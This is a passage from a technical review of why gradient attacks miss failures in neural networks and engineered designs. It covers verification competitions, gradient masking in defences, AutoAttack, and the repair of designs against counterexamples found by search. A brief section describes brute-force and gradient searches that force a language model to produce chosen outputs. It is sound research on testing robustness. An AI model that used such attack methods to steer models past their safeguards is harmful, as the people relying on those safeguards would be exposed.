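Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe SAT ReLU, a set of 100 problems that avoids this difficulty. Its designer generated 50 logic puzzles with a solution and 50 without one, then encoded each as a ReLU network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof, so that a solution to the puzzle is a counterexample. Unlike SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU also includes networks known to be safe, so it can reveal false alarms as well as false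 proofs.

SoundnessBench was among the scored problem sets in 2026, with 60 cases on two new networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results:

| Tool | Proved safe | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
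| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN won the main track and received only one penalty in it. Tools can be penalised for invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate received 955 penalties across the main track, and its author blames the tool's poor result partly on a bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. NeuralSAT's eight penalties therefore do not necessarily mean that it made eight false proofs.

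The 45 counterexamples show that the best tools can now find most failures of this kind. But the team that entered α,β-CROWN also proposed the problem set, so it knew better than its rivals what to look for. Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, found 39 without that advantage.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries one quick method of proof, is the most informative entry about gradient search. Its results on other problem sets show how PGD performs when nobody has hidden the counterexamples. The middle column of the next table gives the largest number of counterexamples that any one tool found.

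| Problem set | Best tool | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 662 | 662 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 33 | 33 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 39 | 35 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 50 | 34 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 6 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |

On the first four sets, PGD found between 81% and 100% as many counterexamples as the best tool. It found none on the last two, whose designers had set out to defeat it. The power-grid team adjusted the failure threshold and the limits on the disturbances until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded.

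Planted failures are therefore a poor guide to how PGD performs on ordinary networks. But the first four rows probably overstate its performance, because they count only failures that some tool found. Several of the tools also start with a gradient attack or a similar search, so a failure that is hard for PGD to find is less likely to appear in the middle column.

One participant, SobolBox, declared networks safe when its search found no counterexample. It samples the allowed inputs, improves the most promising points with a global and then a local optimiser, and reports safety if the outputs it has computed rule out a failure. Its author acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. On a set of 21 image-generation problems in 2026, other tools found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox found ten and received two penalties, consistent with two false claims of safety. In 2025 it received 55 penalties,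 while no other tool received more than five.

The competitions also had to decide when a shallow failure counts. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a network might fail on one machine and pass on another. Since 2026, the disturbance must be strictly within the limits. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Failures planted just beyond the boundary therefore need a large enough negative margin to overturn a proof under this rule.

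In 2026 the organisers penalised a false proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, though they plan to explore using known answers in scoring. The vision-transformer set from 2023 was still in use, and its designers had removed nearly every case in which PGD could find a failure. The tool ACT declared all 200 cases safe and took first place on that set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 safe and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but Marabou's perfect score on the same set in 2023 looked just as convincing.

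### Brute force on a language model

A tester can also establish that failures exist by trying every input in a limited set. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used brute force in this way to find inputs that made a language model produce the output they were looking for. They then ran the gradient-guided searches available at the time on the same tasks, and these often missed solutions that brute force had found.

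Language models are difficult for gradient search because their input is text, which consists of separate units called tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but replacing one token with another is never a tiny change, so the gradient may poorly predict the result.

Nobody trained the model to hide these solutions, so the test is closer to the solver comparisons than to SoundnessBench. However, it covers only tasks with solutions that brute force could find, and brute force quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Later gradient-guided searches have worked much better against language models, so the misses reflect the methods of 2023 more than any permanent limit.

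## Robustness claims overturned by stronger attacks

The networks in SoundnessBench were deliberately designed so that gradient attacks miss their failures. Researchers have also built classifiers with this property by accident and reported them as robust because gradient attacks failed. Stronger attacks later found counterexamples for most of the test images, and sometimes all.

### How a gradient gets masked

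Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding counterexamples that still exist. One cause is the near-zero loss of a very confident classifier, as Lee and Chandrakasan found. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.3 − φ and the wrong label a score of 0, where φ can be between 0 and 0.5. Every φ above 0.3 is a counterexample. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the wrong label is

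p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.3 − φ))

The slope of the cross-entropy loss is also p. At φ = 0 the slope is 0.43, so an attack that increases the loss moves directly toward the counterexamples.

Multiplying both scores by 1,000 doesn't change which is higher at any φ, so the counterexamples are the same. But the correct label's lead at φ = 0 is now 300, and the slope of the loss, 1,000p, is about 5 × 10⁻¹²⁸. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. The softmax is saturated, and the attack stays at φ = 0 and finds no counterexample. An attack on the margin, whose slope is −1,000 everywhere, would succeed.

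*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that cannot be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of a pixel with a row of digits. With ten levels, every brightness between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1111110000, so the slope is zero across that range, as it is on either side of a jump in a simulator.

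Stochastic gradients occur in defences that randomly change the image or the network on each run, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. As in long simulations, vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence puts the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained one on counterexamples from an attack that takes a single large step along the gradient. The network correctly labelled 71% of unaltered test images and 88.5% of images altered by that attack, but none of those altered by PGD. In such networks, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls, so a single large step overshoots the peak.

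### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine methods from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose every paper that claimed but did not prove robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine methods relied on masked gradients. The table shows the robust accuracy claimed for each of the seven and the accuracy that remained after the new attacks.

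| Method | Form of masking | Claimed | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbours | Shattered | No successful attack | 5% |
| Random pruning of neurons | Stochastic | Tested with one step only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
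| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | About 70–95% | 55% |

The rows are not comparable because the papers used different images and limits. The detection method's creators told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims for the other two methods, both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues was still 47% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255.

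To attack shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence forwards unchanged, but replaced the troublesome step with a differentiable stand-in when calculating the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a defence rounds φ to the nearest tenth, and the margin is 0.25 minus the rounded value. The margin's true slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD starting at φ = 0 never moves. Rounding changes φ only slightly, so φ itself can serve as the stand-in, which gives a slope of −1. With steps of 0.02, PGD then reaches φ = 0.26 after 13 steps, which the defence rounds to 0.3, giving a margin of −0.05.

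The counterexample is genuine even if the stand-in is crude, because the margin is computed with the real defence. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked much less well on thermometer encoding and did not work at all on PixelDefend.

Athalye and colleagues attacked defences with stochastic gradients by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step. The resizing defence chooses randomly among 12,528 combinations of image size and position. Its creators had attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations, and wrote that an attack on a larger number would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step, and every image they altered made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance in all ten runs.

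The 55% for Defense-GAN may still be too high. This defence replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found counterexamples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search for the closest image is imprecise, and it altered the counterexamples enough to stop them working.

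Gradient masking can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Because of the masking, the attack used in training could not find the worst changes to each image, so the network never learned to resist them.

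### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can be correct, noise-free and of ordinary size, and still lead away from the counterexamples. The margin is the difference between two scores, so its gradient combines two slopes that can point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where one slope is much larger than the other and sends the attack the wrong way. The next table gives a one-parameter example, where both scores are linear between the listed points.

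| φ | Correct label's score | Rival's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

At φ = 0, moving right lowers the correct label's score by 2 per unit and the rival's by only 1. PGD therefore moves right and stops at φ = 0.5, with a margin of 1.5. An attack that tried only to raise the rival's score would move left to φ = −2, where the classifier is wrong.

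Ma and colleagues' attack starts each run by working on one of the two scores, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then switches to the full margin. They tested it on 17 classifiers, all based on adversarial training. For six of them, it brought robust accuracy more than two percentage points lower than the best single earlier attack they tried. On four classifiers with strongly imbalanced gradients, raising the rival's score alone fooled the network more often than attacking the full margin. On a classifier with standard adversarial training, attacking the full margin worked better.

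They name label smoothing as a major cause. This method trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than 100% probability and share the rest among the other labels.

The optimiser gets stuck at φ = 0.5, an ordinary local minimum. In this small example, random restarts would soon find the failure, since 37.5% of starting points lead to it. In a real image, the two slopes can conflict at thousands of pixels at once, so restarts are much less likely to succeed.

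### AutoAttack

The 2018 re-tests required a new attack for almost every defence. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It consists of four attacks that a tester can run without adjusting any settings.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. This addresses the bouncing in the two-pixel example, where halving the step size four times would have brought the search close enough to the corner to find the counterexample.

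One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone cannot make the attack fail.

Using a second objective also helps when cross-entropy is misleading. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, compare two altered versions of the same image on a real ten-label classifier. The first has the higher loss, 1.196, but the classifier still labels it correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 30% and its closest rival 20%. The second has a loss of only 1.057, but the classifier mislabels it, giving the rival 57% and the correct label 35%. Robey and colleagues demonstrated the same flaw in cross-entropy with a three-label classifier.

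The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It does not use gradients, so gradient masking does not directly affect it.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Combining attacks matters when they succeed on different images. If two attacks fool the classifier on separate 30% portions of the images, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% under both.

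Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. These differences reflect both the better attack and any weaknesses in the original tests.

Gomes's results are easier to interpret, because he ran PGD and AutoAttack on the same classifiers with the same limit of 8/255. For nine of eleven published defences, robust accuracy was 1 to 8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The other two, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering, had the highest accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it by 34.5 and 28.5 points respectively. Both then ranked below eight of the other nine. The table shows these two, a more typical defence and a network trained with gradient clipping.

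| Network | Single step | PGD | PGD, limit doubled | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Pre-training | 61.0% | 56.0% | 25.5% | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

The gradient-free attack in this table is SPSA, which estimates slopes from small random changes to the image. It did not do meaningfully better than PGD on the first two networks, and it did much worse on the others. Gradient-free attacks can therefore also miss adversarial examples, since a search that estimates the same slopes from function values can stop in the same places. All of Gomes's figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so the smaller differences mean little.

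### Conjugate gradients

AutoAttack changes the step size, the objective and the type of search at once, so its success does not show which change matters most. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura and colleagues proposed changing the direction of each step because they suspected that poor conditioning was causing gradient attacks to miss counterexamples.

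The conjugate gradient method combines the current gradient with the direction of the previous step, so that a new step does not undo earlier progress. On a bowl-shaped function with d parameters, it reaches the minimum in at most d steps if each step has the best possible length. In the earlier example with a condition number of 10,000, it would find a counterexample within two steps instead of about 5,500.

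That guarantee does not hold for a neural network, where the margin is not a simple bowl and projection interrupts the steps. Yamamura and colleagues still found that their attack produced more counterexamples than Auto-PGD in fewer steps on most of the robust classifiers they tested. They measured how widely the attack's search points spread, and attribute much of its success to a more diverse search.

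The result supports the idea that some counterexamples are missed because of the direction of the steps. It does not separate the effects of conditioning and diversity, because the new direction changes both. A method designed to correct for uneven curvature might find more counterexamples simply because it explores more of the search space.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of masking. Ordinary supervised training gives the network the correct label for each image and adjusts its probabilities towards that label. In the paper's reinforcement learning, the network picks a label partly at random and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, using a six-layer network.

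| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, total change up to 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Counterexamples made on the supervised network, same limit | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| PGD, each pixel up to 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |

Reinforcement learning seems to raise robust accuracy from 5% to about 56% under PGD with a total change limit of 7.0, but the advantage nearly disappears under Auto-PGD. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's 3,072 colour values.

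Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes counterexamples harder to find but does not remove them. They attribute this to gradients that are smaller and less stable in direction. During a PGD attack on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so successive gradients tended to point in slightly opposing directions.

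The PGD and AutoAttack tests seem to use different limits on changes to the input, so the difference between 56% and 17% does not measure how much PGD missed. The supervised network's accuracy rises from 5.00% under PGD to 15.42% under AutoAttack, which should not happen if the stronger attack has the same limit. The paper gives AutoAttack's limit as 7.0 but does not specify how it measures the size of a change.

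The results for changes to individual pixels provide a better measure. If each of the 3,072 colour values changes by at most 16/255, the total change is at most

(16/255) × √3,072 ≈ 3.48

Every such change is therefore also allowed under the limit of 7.0. PGD found counterexamples of this kind for all but 4.18% of the images. If both tests used the same trained network, then robust accuracy under the larger limit is at most 4.18%. PGD's estimate under that limit was 55.77%, so it missed counterexamples for more than half of all test images. The supervised network's true robust accuracy is at most 0.29%, so PGD missed some counterexamples there too.

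The copied counterexamples support a similar conclusion. They reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.29%, although they came from a different network and the attack never used the target network's gradients.

PGD's settings may partly explain the miss. Zou and colleagues kept the step size fixed at 0.3, and successive gradients that point in opposite directions are typical of a search that keeps jumping across a narrow valley. An ordinary supervised ResNet-18, a larger type of network, also kept 46.08% accuracy under this attack, which they attribute to its smoother structure. A weak attack is the more likely explanation, because PGD reduced Gomes's ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, which allows only much smaller changes.

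Zou and colleagues still see a practical benefit, because an attacker would need something better than standard PGD. Athalye and colleagues rejected this kind of argument in 2018, arguing that a defence does not make a classifier more robust if it only makes counterexamples take longer to find. An attacker who already has a supervised network trained on the same images would hardly be delayed.

The case for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is stronger. With the change to each pixel limited to 8/255, the combination kept 38.49% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.08% for supervised adversarial training. Plain reinforcement learning gained only 2.4 points over plain supervised training in the same test, so the masking described above probably does not account for the whole difference. On CIFAR-100, the combination did slightly worse than its supervised counterpart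 under Auto-PGD. Zou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for these networks, and they acknowledge that such an attack might find more weaknesses.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
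- An attack with no limit on the change does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where gradient attacks do not.
- Raising the limit does not make attacks succeed more often.

Each sign contradicts something that must be true of a good attack. With no limit, for instance, an attacker could turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Raising the limit also keeps every earlier counterexample available, so the true robust accuracy cannot rise.

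Several of the overturned claims showed signs from the start that their gradient attacks were missing counterexamples. The original paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under its own gradient attack but 67% on counterexamples copied from another network. Zou and colleagues also reported lower accuracy on copied counterexamples than under their gradient attack, PGD. When they doubled the perturbation limit from 1.0 to 2.0, accuracy under PGD fell only from 70.11% to 69.05%.

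Finding none of the signs is much weaker evidence, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover all cases. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that nevertheless used the list to rule out masking. They re-examined the defence from one of these papers, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong to make it.

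On photographs from 100 classes, with perturbations limited to 4/255, a network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Adding noise to its weights raised this to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. Every form of noise tested under PGD, on two types of network, likewise made the classifier look more robust until the attack averaged gradients, which showed that the noise had made it easier to fool.

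The claim that the defence passes the checklist comes from its original paper, and Popovic and colleagues did not re-test it. The network with gradient clipping in Gomes's tests is a second counterexample. PGD beat both the single-step and gradient-free attacks on it, doubling the limit lowered its accuracy, and PGD with no limit reduced its accuracy to zero. The network therefore shows none of the four signs that these results can reveal, but its accuracy was still 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

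The signs of obfuscated gradients are more useful when measured by degree than when treated as present or absent. Ma and colleagues say that tests for obfuscated gradients cannot detect imbalanced ones, but Gomes's figures suggest otherwise for two of their most imbalanced networks. Doubling the limit lowered PGD accuracy by only 3.5 points for adversarial interpolation and 6 points for feature scattering, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine published defences. Both networks would have passed a test that checked only whether accuracy fell, but the small size of the falls would have been a reason for suspicion.

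Gomes also proposes measuring the gap between the results of a single-step attack and a much stronger one. A large gap suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to finding counterexamples. But measuring the gap requires running a strong attack, and once that attack has found counterexamples, the gap adds little to the verdict.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that the shape of the loss curve during a PGD attack is a poor guide to a classifier's robustness. The experiments use one small network design and pictures of clothing. One network was trained on counterexamples with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and another with a limit of 0.2. When both were tested with a limit of 0.2, the first had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the second 68.24%, but the loss rose in a similar way during attacks on both.

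However, Durgule recorded those curves with a limit of 0.1, where similar curves would be expected because the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. The gradient directions are more informative. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second, although the second was slightly more robust. Unstable gradients, like those in Zou and colleagues' networks, are therefore not enough to show that an attack is failing.

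The study also found that the number of PGD steps before the network misclassifies an image separates robust networks from weak ones. Like robust accuracy, this measure misses counterexamples that PGD cannot find, because the network still classifies the image correctly at every step. None of the networks was known to mask its gradients, and Durgule did not run a stronger attack, so the experiments cannot show whether any of these measures would reveal that PGD had missed a counterexample.

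The most dependable check in all these cases was to look for a counterexample with a different method. For example, testing the classifier on images altered to fool another network takes only one run per image. If an altered image fools the classifier, it disproves the earlier robustness result for that image, without anyone having to interpret the gradients.

### Which claims get re-tested

The corrections in these papers are far larger than most of the gaps between PGD and exact solvers, which were usually one to three percentage points. This is partly because the solver comparisons used small networks that were easy to verify, while researchers who re-test defences look for ones with surprising results. Gomes chose published defences partly by how their claims compared with their AutoAttack scores, so finding two large corrections out of eleven is weak evidence about defences in general.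 Failed attempts to break a defence are also less likely to be published.

Athalye and colleagues avoided some of this bias by taking every eligible paper from one conference. Their count of seven out of nine is accurate for that group, but the group consisted mostly of new defences, whose creators had kept working until the standard attacks failed. Stopping at that point favours classifiers that mask their gradients as well as those that are robust. An engineer who adjusts a design until PGD no longer finds a failure makes the same selection, even without intending to build a defence.

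The 2018 attacks and AutoAttack are still searches, so the lower figures they produce are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. If an attack lowers measured robust accuracy from 73.5% to 39%, the first figure was too high, but the true one could be anywhere from 0% to 39%. Many attempts to overturn the robustness claims for adversarial training have failed, which makes a large hidden error in those claims less likely.

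## Simulation studies of repairing a design against the failures found

In counterexample-guided repair, engineers search for a disturbance that makes a design fail, change the design to cope with it, and repeat until the search finds no more failures. A local search that misses a failure therefore ends the loop too early and leaves the engineer with an unsafe design that seems to need no further repair.

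### Overfitting to one counterexample

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor. The designer sets a steering offset x, and a gust φ between −1 and 1 pushes the drone sideways. The margin is

m(x, φ) = 1.2 − |x + φ|

With an offset of x = 0.5, the gust φ = 1 gives a margin of −0.3, so the design fails. The best offset against that gust alone is x = −1, which raises the margin to 1.2. But the opposite gust, φ = −1, then gives a margin of −0.8, which is worse than the original failure. Repairing against the second gust alone moves x to 1, where the first gust causes a failure again, and the loop can alternate between these two offsets forever. A designer who keeps both gusts and maximises the lower of the two margins gets x = 0, where the margin is at least 0.2 under every allowed gust.

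Keeping every counterexample does not guarantee that the loop ends. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give an example with one design parameter θ, one disturbance φ between 0 and 1, and the margin θ − φ. The design is safe only if θ is at least 1. Each repair picks the smallest θ that is safe for every φ found so far. If the search returns the worst case, φ = 1, one repair is enough. But it could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each value is a genuine counterexample to the current design, but θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

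Their experiments were more encouraging. They repaired several kinds of network, including digit classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using a solver that could either stop at the first counterexample or compute the worst one. On these two kinds, using the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds of repair, but stopping at the first usually took less time overall.

Another experiment used PGD to search for counterexamples for a digit classifier, and ran the solver only when PGD found none. PGD was about ten times faster than the solver, but the solver often found further counterexamples after PGD could find no more, so the network needed several more repairs. An engineer who relied on PGD alone would have stopped repairing the network while it still had these failures.

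### A growing set of counterexamples

Dawson and Fan's 2022 spacecraft planner keeps the counterexamples it finds. A chaser satellite must come within 0.1 metres of a target, but it must not come within 2 metres until its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. In a second mission, it must also spend ten seconds between 2 and 3 metres from the target before approaching. The design parameters are the waypoints of the planned path and the settings of the controller that follows it. The six disturbance parameters give the chaser's initial position and velocity.

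The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw eight random initial states.
2. Adjust the plan by gradient descent to minimise its average cost over all the states in the set.
3. Use a gradient search to look for the initial state that is worst for the new plan.
4. Add that state to the set and go back to step 2, unless the search found the same state in the previous round or the loop has run ten times.

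In the first mission, 3 of the planner's 50 plans failed under the worst disturbance, compared with 14 of 50 for the next-best method, which optimised each plan against 64 random states. In the second mission, the figures were 4 and 17. The planner typically added only two counterexamples to its initial eight states, and on the first mission it took 54 seconds on average, compared with 114 for the 64-state method. An exact planner could not solve either mission to optimality within an hour, even without considering disturbances.

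One of the algorithm's two weaknesses is that it minimises the average cost, so good performance in most states can outweigh a failure in one. In the corridor example, the average of the margins under the gusts −1 and 1 is 0.2 for every x between −1 and 1. The average is therefore the same for the safe offset x = 0 as for x = 1, which fails badly under one gust. Random disturbances help because gusts near zero favour a small offset.

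The other weakness is that the search for the worst state is local. If the search finds the same state twice, the loop has settled, but that state may be only a local minimum of the margin. Dawson and Fan do not report a separate test on random initial states or describe another way of finding the worst disturbance. Some of the 47 plans that passed on the first mission could therefore still fail.

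### Failures that seemed to be repaired

Their 2023 study adds such a test. The main comparison covers three tasks, each in a small and a large version.

| Task | Designer chooses | Disturbance | Disturbance parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Paths of 6 or 12 searching robots | Paths of 10 or 20 hiding robots | 100 or 200 |
| Formation | Flight paths of 5 or 10 drones | Wind and radio links | 1,280 |
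| Power grid | Settings of generators and loads | State of each transmission line | 20 or 80 |

Dawson and Fan compared their method with two others. One alternates between gradient steps that improve a small group of designs and gradient steps that make a small group of disturbances more harmful. The other, domain randomisation, optimises the design against random disturbances without searching for harmful ones. All the methods used the same number of simulations, and groups of five or ten designs and disturbances.

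Each method produced a final design and a set of predicted failures, meaning the disturbances expected to be most dangerous for that design. Each design was then tested under 100,000 random disturbances. If the predictions were good, few random cases should have been worse than the predicted failures.

In the formation and power-grid tasks, both alternating gradient descent and domain randomisation indicated that the design now coped with every predicted failure, but the random tests showed a long tail of failures. In the search task, gradient descent found useful failures, but domain randomisation did not. The predictions from Dawson and Fan's own method matched the worst random results in all three tasks.

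This is direct evidence of false assurance in simulated physical systems. Nobody had hidden the failures, and they were common enough for random testing to find them. But the paper reports distributions of cost rather than failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much an operator should worry about the tail.

The cause of gradient descent's weakness is also uncertain. Dawson and Fan attribute it to local search, but they do not test whether the searches had reached local minima. For the formation task, the appendix lists a step size of 0.001 and 50 rounds of five steps. If gradient descent used the same settings, a slope of 1 would move a parameter by only 0.25 over the whole run, while the random noise in their own method would typically move it by about 0.7. The gradient search may therefore have run out of steps before it reached a minimum. An engineer would get the same false assurance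 in either case, but would need a different remedy.

### Sampling likely and severe failures

The remedy in the 2023 paper is to draw a varied sample of dangerous disturbances instead of looking for a single worst one. The sampler starts from a prior p₀(φ), which describes how likely each disturbance is in normal operation. It then gives more weight to disturbances with low margins. Written in terms of the margin, the target distribution is

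p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) · e^(−β·m(φ))

The constant β controls how strongly the sampler favours failures. With β = 0 it simply draws from the prior.

To sample from this distribution, Dawson and Fan use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each step proposes a new disturbance

φ′ = φ − τβ∇m(φ) + τ∇log p₀(φ) + noise

where τ is the step size. The first gradient term lowers the margin, as in ordinary gradient descent. The second pulls the search towards likely disturbances. The noise is Gaussian with variance 2τ in each parameter, and lets the search leave a local minimum.

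The algorithm then either accepts the proposal or stays where it is. After correcting for the gradient making some moves more likely than their reverse, it always accepts if the target density is higher at φ′, and accepts with a lower probability if the density is lower. Over many steps, the time spent in each region becomes proportional to that region's probability under the target.

Noise also helps where there is no gradient. In the earlier braking example, a gradient search at φ = 0.49 never moves, although every φ from 0.5 upwards is a failure. With τ = 0.001 and a uniform prior, the first Langevin step has a 41% chance of crossing 0.5, and the algorithm would accept that move.

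Raising β makes more of the samples failures, but it also makes it harder for the sampler to move between dips. In the earlier example of a margin with two dips, the wide dip has a lowest margin of 0.2, the narrow dip reaches −0.2, and the ridge between them is at 1.2. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the density on the ridge is 37% of the density at the bottom of the wide dip, so the sampler crosses easily. But once it has converged, only about 7% of its samples are failures, compared with 3.8% for plain random testing. With β = 10, about 78% of the converged samples would be failures, but the density on the ridge is only 1/22,000 of that at the bottom of the wide dip. A sampler that starts in the wide dip could stay there for a very long time, as a gradient search would.

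Tempering addresses this by starting with β close to zero, so that the sampler can move freely, and then increasing it. The method also runs several chains in parallel from different starting points. The chains alternate between sampling new designs and new failures, so that the predicted failures stay relevant to the current design. In the last few rounds, the gradient-based version can switch to ordinary gradient descent to improve the final answer, a step called quenching. Dawson and Fan found that none of their tasks needed tempering, so their results provide little evidence of how well it works when failures are far apart.

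Even a perfect sampler could miss every failure. Suppose failures have a prior probability of one in a million and margins just below zero, while every safe disturbance has a margin of 5. With β = 1, the target increases the probability of each failure relative to a safe disturbance by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Only about one sample in 6,700 would be a failure, so a group of ten samples would almost certainly contain none.

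### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Dawson and Fan support their method with a theorem that the number of sampling steps grows only with the square of the number of parameters, d. They adapt it from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*. The appendix gives the full bound, up to a constant factor:

steps ≤ e^(40LR²) · L^(3/2)/(μ − L)^(5/2) · √d · (d·ln(L/(μ − L)) + ln(1/ε))^(3/2)

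L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. Outside a ball of radius R, the logarithm of the prior must curve downwards by at least μ in every direction, and μ must be larger than L. The error ε is the largest allowed difference between the probabilities of any set of disturbances under the sampler and under the target.

The last two factors together grow roughly as d², but the first can be very large. When L = 1 and R = 1, it is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Ma and colleagues note that their bound is polynomial in d if LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of d.

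The search task shows how restrictive this is. In the small version, the hiding robots' paths have 50 control points, each with a uniform prior over an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres. The ball must contain the whole set over which the prior is flat, so R² must be at least 50 × (1.6² + 1²) = 178. Even with L = 1, the exponential factor would be about 10³⁰⁹². R² grows in proportion to the number of control points, so the bound is exponential in d.

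A Gaussian prior avoids this factor because it curves downwards everywhere, which allows R = 0. But if μ is larger than L everywhere, the target distribution has only one peak. This is essentially the condition under which Sinha and colleagues' penalty removes all local minima. In that case, the theorem covers a problem that ordinary gradient steps could also solve.

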